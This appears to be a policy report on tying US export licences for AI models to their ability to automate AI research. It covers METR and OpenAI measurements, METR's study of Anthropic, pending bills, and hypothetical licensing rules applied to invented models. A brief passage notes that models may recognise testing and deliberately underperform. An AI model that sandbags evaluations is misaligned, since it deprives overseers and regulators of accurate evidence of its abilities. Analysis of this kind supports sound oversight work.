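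If BIS had required a licence at a horizon of 24 hours, officials could not have said whether Mythos Preview needed one. Revisions to the estimates would cause another problem, because a company could learn after exporting a model's weights that the model needed a licence under the revised figure. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but in March METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

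METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to figures from The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

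The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the completion times for people as estimates. Timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would cost $900,000 at $150 an hour. A year later, at the current rate of progress, METR would need tasks ten times as long.

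A fixed time-horizon threshold would cover more models each year, just as a fixed compute threshold does, but it would mark about the same level of ability for longer. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with that amount today, while a model with a 40-hour horizon on a given suite of tasks will be about as capable as one with that horizon now. Officials would still have to raise the threshold once rivals had models that passed it.

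### Tasks that need judgement

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on these tests than on work whose value takes months to become clear, such as choosing a research direction.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

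Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI ability, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can carry out research tasks that someone else has specified, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which experiments to run. An export rule aimed at full automation would need tests of both abilities, and to test judgement about experiments, the testers themselves have to decide what counts as a good answer.

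### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents succeed at the tasks the company's researchers actually give them. Agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table adds two figures from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

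| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These results look much weaker than METR's. Fitting METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, compared with METR's figure of a working week for Astra. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled roughly every five months, which is also slower than on METR's tests.

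Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data like these to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that nobody should read a one-week horizon as a week of a researcher's job. But the two scales measure time differently. METR times people new to the task, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge the outcome and estimate how long a person would have taken. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegate harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

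Agents also rarely complete longer tasks without help. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text agents produced.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers, in interviews, credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For the newer model, some pre-training staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae also describes a poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That is close to the comparison in OpenAI's definition of High ability in AI self-improvement. So nearly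 all of a company's researchers could prefer a model to a human assistant even though the model fails at more than half of the longer tasks they give it.

### Elicitation and spending

A test result also depends on how the testers prepare and run the model. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence requirement would have no reason to do this work.

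METR has proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500.

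METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run to improve an already fast version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. METR tested only one contest, and its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. But an export rule could set its threshold as an expenditure horizon. Because the horizon is an amount of money, it would not reach a ceiling when models mastered the longest task in a suite.

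The right budget for such a test is hard to choose. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Giving a model $100 per task could lead officials to underestimate what it does for a well-equipped laboratory, while giving it $20,000 could lead them to overestimate its value to a buyer with few chips.

### METR's access to Anthropic

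From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The list of what Anthropic provided, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- scores for unreleased models, with samples of the test tasks
- records of training compute and of how efficiently the company used it
- staff numbers, spending on agents and the amount of code written
- internal analyses, surveys and documents about research by AI
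- about 15 interviews with key staff

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with METR often and prepared much of the data. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

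### The 1.9-fold estimate

METR needed a single measure of ability for models that had taken different tests over several years, so it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the scores. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two took few of the same tests.

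METR compared how fast Anthropic's index scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, which is around Anthropic's own threshold, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the index itself may be a poor measure of progress.

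A few recent models strongly affect the estimate. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it added newer internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models in the data finished training between July and October. Outsiders who studied only the public models would have seen less acceleration.

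METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly always found something close to a doubling. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would cause a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he put the acceleration at a factor of about 1.4. 80,000 Hours reports both his argument and a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That may well be correct, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the redacted material.

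Writing before METR's study, Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection to such measurements in *General capability*. A rate of progress makes sense only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of improvement, and no existing measure of AI ability has that property. Changing the units of the index to tenths of a point would leave METR's ratio at 1.9. But if a point near the top of the scale represented half as much improvement as one lower down, most of the acceleration would disappear, and if it represented twice as much, the acceleration would be far greater.

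METR gave reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, so it may partly have been catching up.

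### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic's compute was growing at a steady rate, which can't by itself explain why ability started to improve faster. The growth in compute probably still produced much of the progress, and a compute threshold could cover all of Anthropic's newest models. But an official who looked only at training totals would have had no sign that research was speeding up.

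METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. On a simple reading, if progress doubled, AI added 0.8 of the old rate and everything else added 0.2. METR was very unsure of the 80% estimate and thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubted these could explain why it lasted.

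Part of the public evidence is that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's figures show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

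METR looked for shortages of compute, data or new ideas that would stop progress within 12 months and found no evidence of a serious shortage. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### Why staff polls are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is different from a gain for the whole company.

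The gap can be large. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The coding then takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%, so the whole project is only about 2.2 times as fast.

People also misjudge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. Current models are far better than the ones in that trial, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason not to base a licence requirement on a survey.

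### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it cut most of the strongest evidence. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the evidence.

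Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could worsen the risks METR was worried about.

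### How a regulator could use this evidence

METR's estimate of 1.9 applies to Anthropic as a company, and no test of a single model's weights could reproduce it. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, and its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that the best models from any company have gained 14 points a year since late 2024.

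A randomised trial can estimate the effect of a particular model more closely. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

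Because the trial used an older model as its baseline, METR did not have to find researchers who still worked without AI. Officials could run the same kind of trial on any model they could access, without needing a company's confidential records. But they would have to keep the baseline model available for years, or the threshold would change with each new comparison. METR's pilot covered only one well-defined task, so it provides no evidence about whether Fable 5 helps people choose better research projects.

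Models may recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, so a low score does not prove low ability. Officials can partly check scores against records of real work. If a model fails most research tasks in a government test but its developer's staff spend thousands of dollars a day using it for research, officials should doubt the test result.

McCandlish argued that evaluators who work inside a company can help with this, because reviewers understand the situation better when they have more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Such evaluators could watch how researchers use a model and ask for a new test as soon as its abilities change. The public would still see only what the company allowed, however, so the problem of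 secret evidence would remain.

METR has also combined tests with company records at several developers. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). All four took part voluntarily. OpenAI has since argued that the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. This requirement would give officials comparable figures from companies that might otherwise refuse to share them.

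This approach works best for American models, because the US government can demand records from the companies that make them. For Chinese models, officials can run task tests and trials on published weights or public accounts, but they have no evaluators inside the companies.

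## US bills and proposals that refer to automated AI research

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward several bills and drafts that deal with AI systems doing AI research. Some would make companies report or test for this ability, and others would limit or ban it. None is law, and any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. None would require an export licence for a model because it can do research, but they describe research ability in legal language, which an export rule based on that ability would also have to do.

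### The Pacing the Frontier letter and IFP's reply

Several of these proposals respond to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

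The letter's signers warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

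IFP replied that "pacing" was vague enough to cover almost any policy, and proposed a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

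An if-then rule is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects full automation to change little can accept a limit that applies only if progress becomes dangerously fast. IFP adds that under such a rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

IFP wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to draft the thresholds with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. CAISI's guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies should divide resources between making models more capable and making them safer. IFP doesn't suggest numbers or ask companies to commit to the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider a response. IFP expects most of the benefit to come from government and industry planning ahead. Under its plan,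 CAISI would need at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and probably much more to manage a real acceleration.

### Reporting models that speed up AI research

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) in June 2026, a month before the letter. His office gives AI systems' ability to accelerate their own development as one reason for the bill in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Moran is the only sponsor, and the bill is with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

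Under the bill, Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for the models it covers. Officials could therefore use training compute, but they would have to give "particular weight" to whether a model can do, or might do, anything on a list of reportable activities. The developer of a covered model would have to report such an activity within seven days of learning of it. The penalty for a violation could reach $2 million a day.

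One item on the list is evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" the research, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. This item applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the ability could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Research ability therefore helps determine both which models the law covers and what their developers must report.

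IFP interprets the bill as covering models that a company uses only internally. The bill's text doesn't mention internal models, but it applies to anyone who "develops or trains a covered model", whether or not they release it.

### Testing research ability without new duties

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act on 29 August. The bill responds directly to the letter, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office. It would require CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems by themselves and to include that ability in its pre-release tests of models. CAISI could also ask companies for their own figures on AI-driven development, including how much work AI completes without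 human review.

According to MeriTalk, Harrigan's office said that participation would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates for companies. A company could therefore decline the tests, and a high score would have no legal consequence. The bill would still require CAISI to develop official tests of research ability, which an export rule based on that ability would need.

The figure for unreviewed work would be harder to interpret. Suppose agents carry out 900 of a company's 1,000 experiments. If staff skim a summary of each one, the company could report no unreviewed experiments. If they check only one in ten, it would report 810, even though its models are equally capable in both cases. CAISI could at least ask how the company produced its estimate, because the bill covers companies' methods as well as their results.

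### Limits on growth, inputs and unsupervised research

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, would go much further. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. They released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, but have not yet introduced it as a bill.

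According to passages quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs" they use to develop new models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment.

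Only the oversight requirement deals directly with who does the research. A limit on growth would apply to fast progress from any cause. A company could exceed it by hiring enough people to double its pace, and could automate all its research without exceeding it if its models kept improving at the old rate. CAISI would also need a scale for measuring growth, and METR's study of Anthropic showed how much the measured growth can depend on the scale.

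"Inputs" could include training compute, so CAISI could use the draft to bring back the older measure. It could also include the chips that run AI systems doing research. California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended a power to cap how much compute a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Officials could enforce such a cap without testing any model's ability, but they would have to distinguish research from other work on the same chips.

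Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if the draft became law in January 2027, CAISI's limits would not start until July 2028. IFP notes that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, four months earlier.

Amodei suggested a different kind of limit on 30 November. His outline for legislation includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This would restrict a use of the model, so officials would not have to measure how much it speeds up research. They would still have to define "powerful" and decide whether, for example, fixing bugs in a training program counts as developing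 the model's successor.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. They introduced it later that month as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The definition also covers systems capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

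This definition fits automated research badly because a model could run a laboratory's experiments and still fall outside the first part if it were much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. The summary also does not specify whether a system has to match an average person or the best experts, or at how many tasks.

Common Dreams reports that Casar responded to Amodei's outline by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". That description doesn't single out research ability either, because people might still be able to control a model that had automated all of a company's research.

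### Bills that count operations or dollars

Other bills on advanced AI still use size to decide which models they cover. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, has the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the state reporting laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The draft it grew out of also limited coverage to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as covering "advanced AI models" and mention neither a number of operations nor a test of research ability.

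The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system if training it would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A model that a company used only for its own research would therefore be exempt, no matter how much research it did.

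### Whether the law can define self-improvement

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) objects that lawmakers can't pause recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, until they define it. He distinguishes an AI system that makes a single, limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. He asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica says he is generally cautious about new regulation, but his examples are a fair test of a definition because AI companies already use agents in both ways.

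People also use terms for automated AI research very differently. In its 2026 proposal for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI describes recursive self-improvement as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI" and says it sees early signs of this in current systems. IFP uses "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire research process. The table shows how these two descriptions and three of the congressional texts apply to Lorica's examples and to full automation.

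| Wording | An agent improves a training pipeline on request | An agent runs experiments and selects the best results | AI runs the whole research process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development "accelerated by AI" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI runs the entire process | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, company figures | Counts as unreviewed if nobody checks the work | Counts as unreviewed if nobody checks the work | Covered |
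| SAFE AI Act draft | Depends on the limits CAISI sets | Depends on the limits CAISI sets | CAISI could ban it |

The results for the AI Incident Reporting Act are uncertain mainly because of the words "when unprompted". OpenAI's agents do research tasks because the company's researchers ask them to. On a literal reading, none of that work would count, and neither would a high score on METR's RE-Bench, since the testers set the tasks. Moran may have meant a model that works without step-by-step instructions. A court could also have trouble deciding whether the words cover an agent told to raise a model's mathematics score that decides by itself to rewrite the training program.

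The bill sets no such condition for hacking or for biological and similar weapons, where it covers any capability that could "materially enable or accelerate" serious harm. Commerce could also cover research ability that doesn't meet the condition, because the bill lets it add other dangerous capabilities to the list by regulation.

"Materially" should cause less trouble, at least for the leading companies. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and thought that the company's use of AI explained most of the change, which would probably count as material. A company whose chief executive signed the July letter would also struggle to argue that it saw no serious implications for public safety. The seven-day deadline suits events that happen on a particular date, such as a break-in or the theft of a file, better than it suits a company's use of AI in research, which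 grows gradually.

A definition based on full automation is much clearer, but a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each training run. The SAFE AI Act's requirement of "meaningful" oversight seems designed to prevent this. CAISI would have to define "meaningful", for example by specifying which decisions a person must make and what information they need. It could revise the requirement without waiting for Congress if its first version failed.

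Lorica's objection is strongest against a ban on self-improvement, because a broad definition would outlaw ordinary work at every leading AI company and a narrow one would be easy to avoid. It is weaker against the two bills on reporting and testing, because a poor definition there would mostly require unnecessary reports or miss useful ones. Its strength against an export licence requirement is somewhere in between, because a company could keep using its model at home while it disputed the definition with BIS, but could lose foreign customers or have to deny some of its own researchers access to the weights.

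### Whether any proposal would require an export licence

None of these bills or proposals would make an export licence depend on a model's research ability. Congress's debates about export controls are mostly about chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a major customer suspected of diverting chips to China.

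IFP's proposal also concentrates on hardware, even though its subject is automated research. IFP argues that policy can restrict access to computing power much more durably than access to algorithms or data. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage over China in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. It proposes better security to keep foreign governments from stealing the weights of a fully automated researcher. It also wants CAISI to draft thresholds for automated research and to advise on export controls for AI products. Officials could combine those two tasks, but IFP doesn't recommend a licence requirement based on the thresholds.

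The SAFE AI Act could have some of the same effects as an export control, because the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But blocking a release would keep the model from American customers as well as foreign ones, whereas an export licensing system lets officials approve a sale to a hospital in Canada and refuse one to a military laboratory in China.

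The research provision in the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a trigger for export controls, because it is the only one in these texts that attaches a legal duty to a particular model's demonstrated ability to speed up or automate AI research. The developer would report to the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. Howard Lutnick's June order against Anthropic followed a report about what one of the company's models could do, and a report on research ability could lead to a similar order.

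The bill is ambiguous about whether Commerce could use a report in this way. Government agencies could not use the information "to regulate" the developer, and a licence requirement is a form of regulation. But they could use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security, which is a standard reason for an export control. Commerce would probably rely on that exception, and a company could challenge its use in court. BIS would also have to use its existing export powers, including the disputed ones behind the June order, and decide for itself how much research ability requires a licence.

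## Four forms of export rule applied to the same five models

No bill ties an export licence to research ability, so comparing such a licence with a compute threshold requires writing rules and applying them to specific models. The four rules, the five models and all the models' numbers below are hypothetical.

All four rules define a transfer as sending a model's weights abroad, posting them online, releasing them to a foreign national inside the United States, or letting a foreign customer spend more than $100,000 a month to run the model remotely. That sum is about what two typical OpenAI researchers used in October. The remote-use provision assumes that Congress gives BIS a power it may not have today. Weights that anyone can already download are exempt.

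Three of the rules also use a research test of 100 tasks, such as speeding up a training script or choosing which experiments to run next. Testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it the best tools available and allow up to $10,000 of inference compute per task. The score is the number of tasks the model completes.

- **Compute rule.** An exporter needs a licence to transfer any model trained with 10^26 or more operations.
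- **Ability rule.** An exporter needs a licence to transfer any model that would score 50 or more.
- **Filter rule.** An exporter must have CAISI test any model trained with 10^25 or more operations before its first transfer, and needs a licence if it scores 50 or more.
- **Developer rule.** A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development must have CAISI test all its models every six months, and needs a licence to transfer any that scores 50 or more.

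The $1 billion figure comes from sample wording in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which is about domestic regulation, not exports.

| Invented model | Training operations | Research score | Developer's yearly research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, which makes film clips | 3 × 10^26 | 2 | $4 billion |
| Distilled model, trained on a closed model's answers | 4 × 10^24 | 62 | $80 million |
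| Internal model, which only its developer's staff use | 8 × 10^26 | 85 | $20 billion |
| Older model, now with new tools and a large inference budget | 6 × 10^25 | 24 at release, 56 now | $3 billion |
| Foreign model with open weights | 5 × 10^25 | 58 | $1.5 billion |

### What each rule catches and misses

| Model | Compute rule | Ability rule | Filter rule | Developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
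| Video | Caught needlessly | Free | Free after a test | Free after a test |
| Distilled | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Internal | Caught, if anyone transfers it | Caught, if anyone transfers it | Caught, if anyone transfers it | Caught, if anyone transfers it |
| Older | Missed | Caught, if the exporter tests it again | Missed | Caught at the next six-monthly test |
| Foreign | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

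The ability rule catches all three American models that can do research, the developer rule catches two, and each of the other rules catches one. A different set of invented models would give different counts, so the reasons for each result matter more than the counts.

The compute rule covers the video model because training on video takes a lot of compute, regardless of what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this among the known faults of compute thresholds, because models for different media use vastly different amounts of compute. An exemption for video models would fix this case, but officials would then have to decide how to treat a model that handles both video and code.

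Three of the rules do not cover the distilled model because both the model and the company that made it are small. A better count of its training compute could bring it under some of them. Suppose the closed model that supplied the answers took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The counting method in BIS's 2025 control would put the distilled model's total just over 2 × 10^26, so the compute rule would apply. Pistillo and Villalobos's simpler correction, which multiplies a distilled model's compute by up to ten, would give 4 × 10^25, which is too low for the compute rule but high enough for the filter rule to require a test.

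New tools raised the older model's score from 24 to 56 with no further training, so its operation count never changed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a distinct one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That provision would not apply here, because adding tools involves no fine-tuning. The filter rule misses the older model only because it requires a single test, and a clause requiring regular retests would correct that. Even then, any weights the company exported while the score was 24 would stay abroad.

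None of the rules can stop a foreign company from posting its own weights, because no American exporter is involved. Anyone can now download the foreign model, which scores 58. Requiring a licence for the older model, which scores 56, therefore keeps almost nothing from rivals, judged by the lower half of the test that Goodman and colleagues devised for supercomputers. If Congress set the threshold at 110% of the best foreign score, as the SCALE Act would do for chips, it would be about 64, and only the internal model would still need a licence. The ability rule's advantage in the table could therefore last only until a foreign developer publishes a comparable model.

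### When the answer is known, and what it costs to find out

| | Compute rule | Ability rule | Filter rule | Developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the exporter knows | Before training | After testing, and the answer can change | Duty to test: before training. Licence: after the test | Duty to test: from the yearly budget. Licence: after the test |
| Who measures | Developer | Exporter | Developer, then CAISI | Accountants, then CAISI |
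| Ways around it | Distil a larger model or stop just short | Underperform or test half-heartedly | Stay below the filter or underperform | Spread spending over several companies or underperform |
| What officials must revise | Operation count | Pass mark | Both numbers | Pass mark and, less often, the spending figure |

Counting operations costs very little. The research test is expensive because a low budget would defeat its purpose. If testers ran each task six times, as METR does, and used the full allowance, one model would cost

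100 × 6 × $10,000 = $6 million

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 models will pass 10^25 operations in 2026. Testing them all would cost up to $192 million, more than twice the $84 million that IFP considers the minimum annual budget for CAISI. The actual cost would be smaller, because the forecast includes models that no American company would export and many runs would finish early. Cutting the allowance to $1,000 a task would lower the maximum to $19 million, but the older model might then score well below 50.

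Under the developer rule, a company with four models would need eight tests a year, costing up to $48 million. That is less than 5% of the spending that brings a company under the rule, so the government could reasonably make the company pay. Under the ability rule, whoever wants to export a model pays for the testing. For the company behind the distilled model, one full test would cost 7.5% of its yearly research spending. It would be tempted to export the weights after getting a low score on a cheap test.

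That temptation is the main weakness of the ability rule. The rule has the best results in the table only if every small developer tests its own models thoroughly and reports a result that will lose it sales. Anthropic's published case that its models posed little risk from automated research did not hold up well when METR (2026) reviewed it, even though Anthropic had far more staff for the job than a start-up would.

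Developers also report their own compute totals, but outsiders have more ways to check them. Ansari describes software that used data such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their training. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide better evidence, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

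Having two numbers helps officials update the filter rule. They can lower the operation count as algorithms improve and raise the pass mark as rivals catch up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models based on the capabilities that laws are meant to address. CAISI could keep a pass mark current in the same way, but exporters would need notice before each change.

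### Compute as a filter, with tests to follow

The idea behind the filter rule comes mainly from Heim and Koessler. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional its consequences should be. They also accept precautions based on compute if a developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

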